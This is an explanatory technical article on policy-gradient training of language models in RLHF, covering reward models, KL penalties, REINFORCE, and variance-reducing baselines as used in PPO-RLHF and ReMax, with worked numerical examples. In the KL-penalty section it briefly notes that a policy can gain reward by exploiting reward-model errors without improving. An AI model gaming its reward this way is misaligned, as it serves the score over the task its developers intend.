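# Policy gradients with advantage baselines in PPO-RLHF and ReMax

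## Language models as policies and the goal of expected reward

Policy-gradient methods are reinforcement-learning algorithms. With a language model, they sample responses, score each one, and adjust the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Developers use these methods in a stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). PPO-RLHF applies proximal policy optimization (PPO) to language models, and ReMax is a simpler alternative. Both subtract a baseline from each response's score before adjusting the model. PPO-RLHF trains an additional network to supply the baseline, while ReMax uses the score of the response the model produces when it takes the most probable token at every step.

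### How a language model produces a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "learning" can be a single token but more commonly splits into "learn" and "-ing" (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). The vocabulary is the set of all tokens. GPT-2, which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained from human comparisons in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the more recent Llama 3 has about 128,000.

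Given a piece of text, the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. This repeats until the software draws an end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a length limit.

Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of the response y. The probability of the whole response is then

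π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

This is the chain rule of probability. It holds even when the tokens depend on each other, because each factor is conditioned on every token before it. If the network gives the three tokens of a short answer the probabilities 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the answer has probability 0.684. Longer responses have very small probabilities even when every token is easy to predict. For example, 200 tokens at 0.9 each give a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. Software therefore works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

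In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. A language model fits this definition without any change to the network. Ziegler and colleagues fix the beginning of the text to the prompt x and let the model generate the rest, y, so the policy is π(y|x).

### The three stages of RLHF

The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022). OpenAI used it to build its InstructGPT models, and about 40 contractors supplied the human data.

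The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Labelers write good responses to prompts, and the developers train a pretrained model to predict those responses token by token. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. Demonstrations are expensive, and qualities such as tone or politeness are hard to capture in one correct answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. Ziegler and colleagues tried asking for numerical grades early on, but found that people could not give consistent fine-grained numbers.

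The second stage therefore collects comparisons and fits a reward model to them. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a complete response y. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

To turn choices into numbers, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the outcome of paired comparisons. If y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one, the model puts the probability of that choice at

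P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), averaged over the recorded pairs. If the reward model scores one response 1 higher than the other, the loss is 0.31 when the labeler picked that response and 1.31 when the labeler picked the other. The update raises the reward of the picked response relative to the other.

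Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by supposing that a labeler perceives the reward of each response plus some random noise, and picks the response with the larger total. If the noise terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, the probability of each choice is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability. This derivation treats disagreement between labelers as noise around one shared reward, which is a strong assumption. InstructGPT's labelers agreed on about 73% of comparisons, and some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in taste. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), Sun, Shen and Ton also consider it unclear why a model developed for multi-player games should carry over to language-model responses, where each response is compared with only a few others.

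The loss depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the loss, and since labelers compare responses to the same prompt, the added constant could differ from prompt to prompt. A reward of 1.3 therefore has no meaning by itself. As a convention, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the rewards so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

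The third stage is reinforcement learning. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts from customers, with no demonstrations and no comparisons attached. The model being trained generates a response to each prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm updates the policy. Human judgment reaches the policy in this stage only through the reward model. (Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the policy on the comparisons themselves and does without a separate reward model.)

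Within a single round, human comparisons end with the second stage. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the second and third stages, collecting new comparisons of responses from the latest policy, although most of their own comparisons were of responses from the supervised models. The benefit of fresh comparisons seems to depend on the task. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting labels during reinforcement learning and retrained the reward model 19 times. For summaries of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the resulting policy to one trained with a fixed reward model 71% of the time. The two approaches did about equally well at continuing a text in a given style.

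### Expected reward and the KL penalty

The expected reward is the average of r(x, y) over the training prompts x and over responses y that the policy itself generates. Reinforcement learning aims to raise this average, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where the model started:

J = E[r(x, y)] − β × E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))].

E is the average over prompts and sampled responses, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy usually taken after supervised fine-tuning. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model, which is zero when the two give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

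The same objective can be read as the average of a modified reward for each response:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

Suppose the policy assigns probability 0.4 to a response and the reference model assigns it 0.1. The logarithm of the ratio is 1.39, so with β at 0.1, 0.14 is subtracted from the response's reward. If the policy assigns a response a lower probability than the reference model does, the response receives a small bonus instead.

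The penalty is needed mainly because the reward model is reliable only near the text it was fitted on. Far from that text its scores can be wrong, and a policy trained on them alone may gain reward through those errors without getting better. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) gives a second reason, which is that the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, since concentrating probability on a few responses raises the log-ratio. In the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty was also part of the task, because labelers judged only style and the penalty was meant to keep the continuations coherent and on topic.

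Ziegler and colleagues found that training runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference model. In some experiments they therefore set a target distance and raised or lowered β by at most 2% at each update to keep the policy near it. As another safeguard, the objective for the final InstructGPT models included a term that rewarded the policy for still predicting ordinary pretraining text.

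The reward can come from a program instead of human comparisons. In mathematics, the program can compare the final answer with a known solution and return 1 or 0. This practice is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces how it entered the standard recipes. Tülu 3 used it for a short final stage on about 10,000 prompts, and DeepSeek-R1 made it the centre of large-scale training on reasoning problems. The objective keeps its form, with the checker's result in place of r(x, y), but Lambert reports that many of these systems set the KL penalty to zero. One plausible reason is that a fitted reward model can lose accuracy as the policy moves away from its starting point, while an exact check does not, although it can still have loopholes.

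### Tokens as actions, or the whole response as one action

Researchers describe this problem in two ways. In the token-level description, the state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and each new token is an action. The reward model gives a score only at the last token. Stiennon and colleagues set up their summarization training this way. In the whole-response description, the state is the prompt, the entire response is a single action, and the episode ends once the response receives its reward. Reinforcement-learning researchers call such a one-step problem a contextual bandit.

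Treating each token as an action leads to the same objective as treating the whole response as one action. In a general reinforcement-learning problem, the probability of an episode is the probability of the first state, multiplied at each step by the probability of the chosen action and the probability of the state that follows it. The last factor matters for a robot, for example, because it may slip when it takes a step. In text generation, the next state is always the old text with the chosen token added, so every transition probability is 1. The probability of an episode is therefore the probability of the prompt times the product of the token probabilities, and that product is π(y|x), the probability of the response as a single action.

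The rewards also agree. In the token-level description, each token yₜ has a penalty of β log(π(yₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ|sₜ)), where sₜ is the text before it. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so these penalties add up to β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). Subtracting this sum from the final score gives R(x, y). Each response has the same probability and the same total reward under both descriptions, so for any policy, the average reward is also the same under both.

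This argument requires that rewards count in full however late they arrive. Many reinforcement-learning problems use a discount factor γ below 1, which shrinks a reward for every step of delay. With γ at 0.99, a score that arrives on the last of 200 tokens would count for only about 14% of its value at the first token, so longer responses would be penalized for their length alone. RLHF systems almost always set γ to 1. Lambert expects discounting may become relevant again for models that call tools or browse the web. In those settings, tools return text that the policy did not generate, so the last token alone no longer determines the next state.

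Although the objective is the same, the choice of description affects the algorithm. PPO-RLHF needs the token-level view because it estimates how well a half-finished response is going. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that this is unnecessary, since partial responses have no true reward, and that the whole response is the more natural action. Researchers often mix the two views. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, call their environment a bandit but apply the KL penalty to each token.

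### Why ordinary backpropagation does not reach the objective

Backpropagation computes how a small change in each parameter would change a loss. It requires every step from the parameters to the loss to be smooth. Supervised fine-tuning meets this requirement because the text is given in advance and its log-probability varies smoothly with the parameters.

In reinforcement learning, backpropagation cannot carry a gradient from the reward to the parameters through the random draw of tokens. If a small change in the parameters raises the probability of a token from 0.300 to 0.301, the draw still returns either the same token as before or a different one, with nothing in between. The reward is a number assigned to the finished text. A reward model is differentiable, but the gradient of its score stops at its input tokens. A program that checks answers usually provides no gradient at all.

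The expected reward, however, varies smoothly with the parameters. For a given prompt, it is the sum of π(y|x) × r(x, y) over all possible responses, and small changes to the parameters change the weights π(y|x) only slightly. This sum has too many terms to differentiate directly. With GPT-2's vocabulary and the 24-token continuations that Ziegler and colleagues generated, there are about 7 × 10¹¹² possible responses to each prompt. Training therefore has to estimate the gradient from a small number of sampled responses. Ahmadian and colleagues do this with REINFORCE, a 1992 estimator that needs only the rewards of the sampled responses and the gradients of their log-probabilities.

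## The policy gradient formula for sampled responses

For a single prompt x, the expected reward is J = Σ π(y|x) × r(x, y), summed over all responses y. Its gradient, ∇J, lists the derivative of J with respect to each of the model's parameters. A small step along the gradient raises J. The policy gradient formula expresses ∇J as an average over responses from the policy, which we can estimate from a few samples. The formula is easiest to derive without the KL penalty, which we can include in the reward afterwards.

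### The log-derivative identity

Changing the parameters changes the probabilities, but the reward of any given response stays the same. Differentiating the sum therefore gives

∇J = Σ ∇π(y|x) × r(x, y).

Sampling cannot estimate this sum as it stands. Samples estimate averages, in which the probability of each response multiplies some quantity, and here ∇π(y|x) stands where the probability should be. A rule of calculus solves the problem. The derivative of log u is the derivative of u divided by u, so

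∇log π(y|x) = ∇π(y|x) / π(y|x), which means ∇π(y|x) = π(y|x) × ∇log π(y|x).

Substituting this into the sum gives

∇J = Σ π(y|x) × r(x, y) × ∇log π(y|x) = E[r(x, y) × ∇log π(y|x)].

The score of a response y is ∇log π(y|x). Moving the policy's parameters a small step in this direction makes the response more probable. The formula averages the scores of sampled responses, weighting each by its response's reward. The reward is used only as a number, so it does not need to be differentiable.

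The code that computes this average does not weight each response by π(y|x). As Lambert explains in *Lecture 3*, sampling already accounts for this weighting, because more probable responses appear more often in the batch.

### An example with two responses

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A with a reward of 3 and B with a reward of 1, and the policy has a single parameter z. This parameter is a logit, a number that the function σ from the Bradley-Terry formula converts into a probability. The policy produces A with probability σ(z) and B with probability 1 − σ(z). At z = −0.405, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, and the expected reward is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8.

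With so few responses, we can calculate the gradient directly. The derivative of σ(z) is σ(z) × (1 − σ(z)), or 0.24, so a small increase in z moves probability from B to A at a rate of 0.24. Each unit of probability moved from B to A raises the expected reward by 3 − 1 = 2, so the true gradient is 0.24 × 2 = 0.48.

The policy gradient formula gives the same answer. The score of A is 0.24 / 0.4 = 0.6, and the score of B is −0.24 / 0.6 = −0.4. Weighting each score by its probability and reward gives 0.4 × 3 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 1 × (−0.4) = 0.48. The probabilities of A and B change by equal amounts, but A has the larger score because the policy samples it less often.

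### REINFORCE, bias and variance

In practice, the software draws N prompts, samples a response to each, and computes

ĝ = (1/N) × Σ r(xᵢ, yᵢ) × ∇log π(yᵢ|xᵢ).

It then adds α × ĝ to the parameters, where α is a small positive number called the learning rate. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced this method, called REINFORCE, for neural networks with random units and showed that its updates follow the gradient of expected reward. The name stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the learning rate, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline, and the characteristic eligibility is the score.

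An estimator is unbiased if its average over all the samples it could draw equals the true value. With one sample, the estimate in the example is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 if the policy produces A and 1 × (−0.4) = −0.4 if it produces B. (The expected reward is also 1.8, but this is a coincidence.) The average is 0.4 × 1.8 + 0.6 × (−0.4) = 0.48, which is the true value, so the estimator is unbiased. Neither individual estimate is close to 0.48, however.

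The variance of the estimates is their average squared distance from their mean. Here it is 0.4 × (1.8 − 0.48)² + 0.6 × (−0.4 − 0.48)² = 1.16. Its square root, the typical error of a single estimate, is 1.08, more than twice the gradient. Averaging N independent samples divides the variance by N, so 100 samples would reduce it to 0.0116 and the typical error to about 0.11.

Because both rewards are positive, REINFORCE makes whichever response it samples more probable, even the worse one. With a learning rate of 0.1, sampling A, the better response, raises A's probability from 0.400 to 0.444, while sampling B lowers it to 0.390. The policy samples B 60% of the time, so 60% of single-sample updates go the wrong way. The policy improves on average only because the updates in the right direction are larger.

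The estimator is unbiased only if the samples come from the right distributions. Han and Hu (2026) note in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that samples for one fixed prompt estimate only that prompt's gradient. Estimating the gradient of the whole objective also requires drawing prompts from the training distribution. The responses must come from the current policy, or the estimator needs a correction. Even responses generated with the current parameters can come from a slightly different distribution, because many systems generate text with one program and train with another, and the two can compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters.

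### Splitting the score into tokens

Because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so is its score:

∇log π(y|x) = Σ ∇log π(yₜ|sₜ), where sₜ is the prompt and the tokens before yₜ.

REINFORCE multiplies each token's score by the reward of the whole response. If a 200-token answer contains one mistake and receives a low reward, all 200 tokens receive the same low weight. The gradient distinguishes good tokens from bad ones only when it is averaged over many responses.

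When rewards arrive during the response, the software can give different tokens different weights. The reason is that the score averages to zero. By the log-derivative identity,

E[∇log π(y|x)] = Σ π(y|x) × ∇log π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇ Σ π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities always add up to 1, so making one response more probable must make others less probable. In the example, 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × (−0.4) = 0. The same holds for the choice of a single token after any given text.

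Suppose a reward arrives at the tenth token. That reward is already fixed when the policy samples the twentieth token, so multiplying it by the twentieth token's score gives zero on average and only adds noise to the estimate. We can therefore weight each token's score by only the rewards from that token onwards, called the reward-to-go. This removes the noise and leaves the estimator unbiased.

If the only reward comes at the end of the response, this changes nothing, because the reward-to-go at every token is the full reward and all tokens keep the same weight. It matters in RLHF mainly because the KL penalty has a term at every token.

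### The KL penalty inside the reward

The derivation assumed that the reward of a given response does not depend on the parameters. The modified reward R(x, y) does depend on them, because its KL penalty contains the policy's own probability. Write ℓ(y) for the log-ratio log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). The KL divergence is Σ π(y|x) × ℓ(y), and the product rule gives its gradient two parts:

Σ ∇π(y|x) × ℓ(y) + Σ π(y|x) × ∇ℓ(y).

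The reference model is frozen, so ∇ℓ(y) is simply the score, and the second part is the average score, which is zero. By the log-derivative identity, the first part equals E[ℓ(y) × ∇log π(y|x)]. The gradient of the full objective is therefore

∇J = E[(r(x, y) − β ℓ(y)) × ∇log π(y|x)].

So the software can subtract β times the log-ratio from the reward, treat the result as a constant, and run REINFORCE as before.

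In the example, suppose the reference model gives A probability 0.1 and B probability 0.9. The log-ratios are 1.39 and −0.41, and the gradient of the KL divergence is 0.43. With β at 0.1, the penalty reduces the gradient of the objective from 0.48 to 0.437.

Each token's weight should include the penalties from that token onwards. For example, if a three-token response has a final reward of 2 and penalties of 0.10, 0.05 and −0.02 after multiplication by β, the weights are 1.87, 1.97 and 2.02. Treating the response as one action would give all three tokens a weight of 1.87, which is also unbiased but noisier. Subtracting only each token's own penalty would be wrong, because a token also affects the penalties that follow it. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, tested this by training a model with 8 billion parameters to match one with 70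 billion. The KL divergence fell faster when the estimate included each token's effect on later tokens, and faster still when it also left out the earlier penalties.

### What happens if the log-ratio is differentiated

Adding the log-ratio of each sampled response to the loss and applying automatic differentiation does not give the gradient of the KL divergence, even though the average log-ratio equals the KL divergence. Automatic differentiation ignores how the parameters affect which tokens are sampled, so it returns only the second part of the gradient, which averages to zero. In the example, it returns 0.6 or −0.4, while the correct average is 0.43. The reference model has no influence on the result, and a larger β only adds more noise.

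Tang and Munos confirmed this in a small simulation with 100 possible responses. When they used this gradient to pull a policy towards the reference model, the KL divergence rose, probably because the parameters drifted at random. Differentiating the product of the log-probability and the log-ratio, with the log-ratio held constant, gives the right gradient. So does differentiating half the squared log-ratio, even though that quantity is a biased estimate of the KL divergence.

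The mistake also affects full-size training. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers. Differentiating the log-ratio made training unstable for several values of β. When training remained stable, the models performed about as well as models trained with no penalty, as expected mathematically.

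A related practice has a less obvious flaw. GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, adds a different estimate of the KL divergence to the loss:

π_ref/π − 1 − log(π_ref/π).

This estimate also averages to the KL divergence, and it usually varies less from sample to sample. Differentiating it pulls the policy towards the reference model, but for a single choice it follows the gradient of the KL divergence with the two models swapped. In the example, this gives 0.30 instead of the correct 0.43. Moving the estimate into the reward does not help, because the penalty is then held constant, and the part this omits averages to zero for the log-ratio but not for this estimate. When Shah and colleagues put this estimate in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β they tried.

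It is less clear how much the GRPO version hurts results in practice. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems and found that the GRPO version and the correct gradient led to similar rewards at similar distances from the reference model. They suggest that the two divergences are nearly equal when the policy stays close to the reference model. Shah and colleagues found a clearer difference on test questions. With β at 0.05, putting the log-ratio in the reward gave better scores than the GRPO version on Qwen2.5-7B, with average relative gains of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. However, both methods did better with lower values of β, so this setting may hardly need a penalty. These experiments are therefore less informative about RLHF with a fitted reward model, where the penalty matters more.

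### The loss in the code

Machine-learning libraries minimize a loss and compute its gradient automatically. To use them for REINFORCE, programmers write an expression whose gradient is −ĝ:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ R(xᵢ, yᵢ) × log π(yᵢ|xᵢ), with each R(xᵢ, yᵢ) held constant.

The code adds up the token log-probabilities of each response, multiplies the sum by the reward, averages over the batch and flips the sign. The main loop of ReMax, which also subtracts a baseline, takes six lines.

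The value of this loss does not measure progress. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial on policy optimization, warns that the loss does not approximate the expected reward even on average. Only its gradient is useful, and only at the parameters that generated the samples. The two-response example, without a KL penalty, shows how misleading the value can be:

| Probability of A | Expected reward | Average loss |
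|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.51 |

If the probability of A fell from 0.4 to 0.1, the loss would fall by almost half even though the policy got worse. The average reward of fresh samples is a better measure of progress, together with the KL divergence if the objective includes a KL penalty.

Supervised fine-tuning minimizes a similar expression, −log π(y|x), in which every response has a weight of 1. The target text stays the same throughout training, so a falling loss means that the model assigns that text a higher probability. REINFORCE, as *ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes it, also maximizes the likelihood of responses, but it weights them by reward and samples them from the policy.

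When the policy trains on its own samples, all the information about how to improve has to come from the rewards. If a person supplied A as the target text in the example, each update would use A's score with a weight of 1 and push A's probability towards 1. If the policy sampled its own responses and gave each a weight of 1, the updates would be 0.6 with probability 0.4 and −0.4 with probability 0.6. These average to zero, so the policy would have no tendency to improve.

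## Baselines and the variance of the gradient estimate

A baseline is a number b that the software subtracts from the reward before multiplying by the score. Each sampled response then contributes

(r(x, y) − b) × ∇log π(y|x).

The difference r(x, y) − b estimates the response's advantage, meaning how much better the response is than the policy's average. A suitable b makes individual contributions to the gradient estimate vary much less without changing their average.

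In the two-response example, with A at probability 0.4, let the baseline b be the expected reward, 1.8. Sampling A now gives an estimate of (3 − 1.8) × 0.6 = 0.72, and sampling B gives (1 − 1.8) × (−0.4) = 0.32. The average is still 0.48, but the variance falls from 1.16 to 0.038, so one sample with this baseline is about as accurate as the average of 30 without it. Sampling B now also makes B less probable instead of more, because its reward is below the baseline. With a learning rate of 0.1, A's probability rises from 0.400 to 0.417 if the policy samples A and to 0.408 if it samples B.

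A baseline also removes the effect of the reward model's arbitrary zero point. If the reward model scored A and B 5 points higher, at 8 and 6, the true gradient would still be 0.48, but the variance without a baseline would be 12.4. The expected reward would also rise by 5 points, so subtracting it would give the same estimates as before. This works even if the offset differs from prompt to prompt, because each prompt has its own expected reward.

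### Why the average gradient does not change

The proof takes one line. For a given prompt, the average score is zero, so for any fixed number b,

E[b × ∇log π(y|x)] = b × E[∇log π(y|x)] = 0.

Subtracting b from the reward therefore subtracts zero from the average estimate, which remains ∇J.

The baseline b can be random, and it can depend on the prompt and on the current parameters, provided the software treats it as a constant when differentiating the loss. Han and Hu's condition is that, given the prompt, b must be independent of the response y whose score it multiplies. The average of b times the score then equals the average of b times the average score, and the average score is zero. The proof needs only that b and the score be uncorrelated, but independence is easier to guarantee. The reward of the greedy response, which ReMax uses, meets the condition. So does the average reward of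 other responses that the policy sampled independently for the same prompt.

If the baseline changes from token to token, the condition applies at each position. The baseline for token yₜ can depend on the prompt and the tokens before yₜ, because the score of yₜ averages to zero after any given text. It cannot depend on yₜ or later tokens. The value model in PPO-RLHF can therefore supply a different baseline for every token.

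The proof also assumes that the responses come from the policy being trained. Suppose the program that generates text gives A a probability of 0.5, while the training program computes 0.4. The average score over the generated responses is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1 instead of zero, so the baseline affects the average estimate. That average is 0.70 without a baseline and 0.52 with a baseline of 1.8. The true gradient is 0.48, so the baseline reduces the error in this example. Weighting each sample by the exact ratio of the two probabilities removes the dependence on the baseline. Han and Hu show that the dependence generally returns if the software limits those ratios, which is common practice.

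### Baselines that depend on the response

Suppose the baseline is a network's prediction of the reward, based on the prompt and the complete response. If the network predicts 2.5 for A and 0 for B, the two estimates are 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and 1 × (−0.4) = −0.4. Their average is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × (−0.4) = −0.12. The true gradient is 0.48, so the average has the wrong sign, and training would make the better response less probable. In effect, training maximizes the average of the reward minus the prediction, which is larger for B.

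A more accurate network would not fix this. If it predicted both rewards exactly, every gradient estimate would be zero, so the estimates would have no variance but the policy would never change.

Some violations of the condition are harmless. If the software samples G responses to a prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline for each, every response contributes to its own baseline. Han and Hu show that this only multiplies the average gradient by (G − 1)/G, which a slightly larger learning rate offsets.

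The proof can also fail because of how the software averages the samples. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method for problems with right and wrong answers that averages the scores of only the correct responses. It divides by the number of correct responses, which depends on every response in the sample, so a constant subtracted from each reward would no longer average to zero. The method instead subtracts the average of all the sampled scores, which does average to zero. This generally reduced the variance in practice, especially with few responses per prompt.

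### The baseline with the least variance

A language model has many parameters, so the score is a long list of numbers. Write s for the score and ‖s‖² for its squared length, the sum of the squares of those numbers. The variance of a single estimate, added up over all parameters, is

Var(b) = E[(r − b)² × ‖s‖²] − ‖∇J‖².

The second term does not depend on b. Setting the derivative of the first term to zero gives E[(r − b) × ‖s‖²] = 0, and therefore

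b* = E[r × ‖s‖²] / E[‖s‖²].

The baseline b* that minimizes the variance is an average reward in which each response is weighted by ‖s‖², where s is the gradient of the response's log-probability. Responses with larger gradients move the parameters further, so the baseline has to fit their rewards more closely. Any other baseline b adds (b − b*)² × E[‖s‖²] to the variance.

In the example, the squared scores are 0.36 for A and 0.16 for B, so

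b* = (0.4 × 0.36 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.16 × 1) / (0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16) = 2.2.

With this baseline, A gives 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and B gives −1.2 × (−0.4) = 0.48. Both estimates equal the true gradient, so the variance is zero. A single number can make the two estimates equal because there are only two responses and one parameter. With more responses, some variance usually remains.

Richard Sutton proposed the average reward as a baseline in 1984. Williams proved that a constant baseline introduces no bias, but found no basis for choosing one constant over another. In 1990, Peter Dayan solved the case of two actions, where the best baseline weights each reward by the probability of the other action. In the example, this gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2. Weaver and Tao, in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2001, posted online in 2013), confirmed Dayan's result and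 extended the analysis to tasks with many steps. Han and Hu credit the general formula for the best baseline to a 2004 paper by Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter.

If the objective includes a KL penalty, the same derivation applies to the modified reward R(x, y). *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Sheng and Zheng, 2025) gives this version. With the reference model from the earlier example and β = 0.1, the optimal baseline falls from 2.2 to 2.13.

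### Why the mean reward is usually not optimal

The optimal baseline differs from the mean reward by

b* − E[r] = Cov(r, ‖s‖²) / E[‖s‖²],

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if high-reward responses tend to have longer scores. The mean is optimal only when the covariance is zero. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) makes this point about language models, where the mean is a widespread choice.

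In the example, the quality of the mean as a baseline depends on how often the policy already produces A:

| Probability of A | Mean reward | Optimal baseline | Variance with no baseline | Variance with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 0.706 | 0.230 |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.162 | 0.038 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.130 | 0.230 |

When A's probability is 0.9, the mean baseline gives a higher variance than no baseline. B is now rare, so its score is −0.9, compared with 0.1 for A, which makes B's gradient estimate far more sensitive to the baseline. But the mean is close to A's reward because A is common. B's reward minus the mean is −1.8, so sampling B gives an estimate of −1.8 × (−0.9) = 1.62, nine times the true gradient of 0.18. In this example, the mean baseline increases the variance whenever A's probability is above 5/6.

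Weaver and Tao's main theorem is that, in tasks that continue indefinitely, the variance-minimizing constant baseline approaches the average reward as the discount factor approaches 1. In a simulated three-state system, the best baseline rose from about 0.6 times the average reward at a discount factor of 0.4 to nearly the full average at 0.99. In such tasks, most of the rewards that follow an action come too late for the action to affect them, so their covariance with the action's score fades. The theorem does not cover a language model's response, which ends, usually with a single reward, so the covariance can remain large even with a discount factor of 1.

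Response length is one likely source of this covariance. Token scores at different positions are uncorrelated on average, so the expected squared norm of a response's score is the sum of the expected squared norms of its token scores. If tokens are otherwise similar, a response with three times as many tokens has an expected squared norm about three times as large. Suppose half of the responses to a prompt have 100 tokens and a reward of 1, and the other half have 300 tokens and a reward of 2. The mean reward is 1.5, but the optimal baseline is (100 × 1 + 300 × 2) / 400 = 1.75. Han and Hu argue that longer responses tend to earn higher rewards, so the mean may be far from optimal and the best baseline is often above it, but they do not measure this effect.

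The available measurements complicate the argument. In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimated squared score lengths while training models on mathematics problems. (These are not the Li and Xu of the ReMax paper.) Responses with the same number of tokens had widely different values, and among responses to the same prompt, the longer ones had lower values. Longer responses can have lower values if the model is more confident about each token in them, since tokens with probabilities near 1 have scores near zero. The measurements rely on an approximation of the score and cover only mathematics, but they suggest that the number of tokens in a response is, by itself, a poor predictor of its squared score length.

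Confidence can also lower the optimal baseline. As training makes good responses common, their scores shrink, and the rare bad responses have the longest scores. The covariance then becomes negative and the optimal baseline falls below the mean, as in the last row of the table. Which effect dominates has to be measured for each model and task, and may change during training.

### Estimating the optimal baseline in a language model

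The formula for b* needs the squared length of each response's score, which ordinary training does not compute because backpropagation normally runs on a whole batch and gives only the combined gradient. Huang and colleagues compute this squared length separately for each response. They then set each response's baseline to the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, weighted by their squared score lengths. Leaving out the response itself keeps the baseline independent of that response.

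The weighted baseline was tested by training Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers. Compared with an unweighted average of the other responses' rewards, it reduced the variance, relative to the squared length of the gradient, from about 16,700 to 13,400. Accuracy rose by 1.2 percentage points on MATH-500, by about 2 points on GSM8K and OlympiadBench, and by 7.5 points on AMC23, though AMC23 has only 40 problems, so that gain amounts to three of them. The weighting seems to help, but it removes only about a fifth of the relative variance.

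The Optimal Token Baseline avoids the extra backpropagation and gives each token position its own baseline. For N responses to the same prompt, the baseline at position t is

Bₜ = Σ Wₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ Gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ / Σ Wₜ⁽ⁱ⁾, summed over the responses i = 1, …, N.

Gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the reward-to-go of response i, and Wₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ approximates the sum of its squared token scores up to position t. When the only reward comes at the end, the baseline changes along the response only because the weights change.

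To approximate a token's squared score, the method uses the gradient with respect to the model's output logits instead of its parameters. This has a simple formula:

wₜ = 1 − 2π(yₜ|sₜ) + Σ π(v|sₜ)², summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary.

The model already computes these probabilities, so the calculation takes almost no extra compute. When the model gives one token probability 0.9 and another 0.1, wₜ is 0.02 if it samples the first and 1.62 if it samples the second. For the last layer of the network, the squared gradient is very nearly proportional to wₜ, because the layer's input has an almost constant length. Li and colleagues assume that the same proportionality holds for the rest of the network.

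The weights rest on less well-supported assumptions. The exact optimum for a token depends on the inner products between its score and those of all other tokens in the response, and storing that many gradients is impractical. The derivation avoids computing these inner products by assuming that the scores within a response point in similar directions. This assumption cannot hold in general for responses from the current policy, because a later token's score averages to zero given the preceding text, and so does its inner product with any earlier score.

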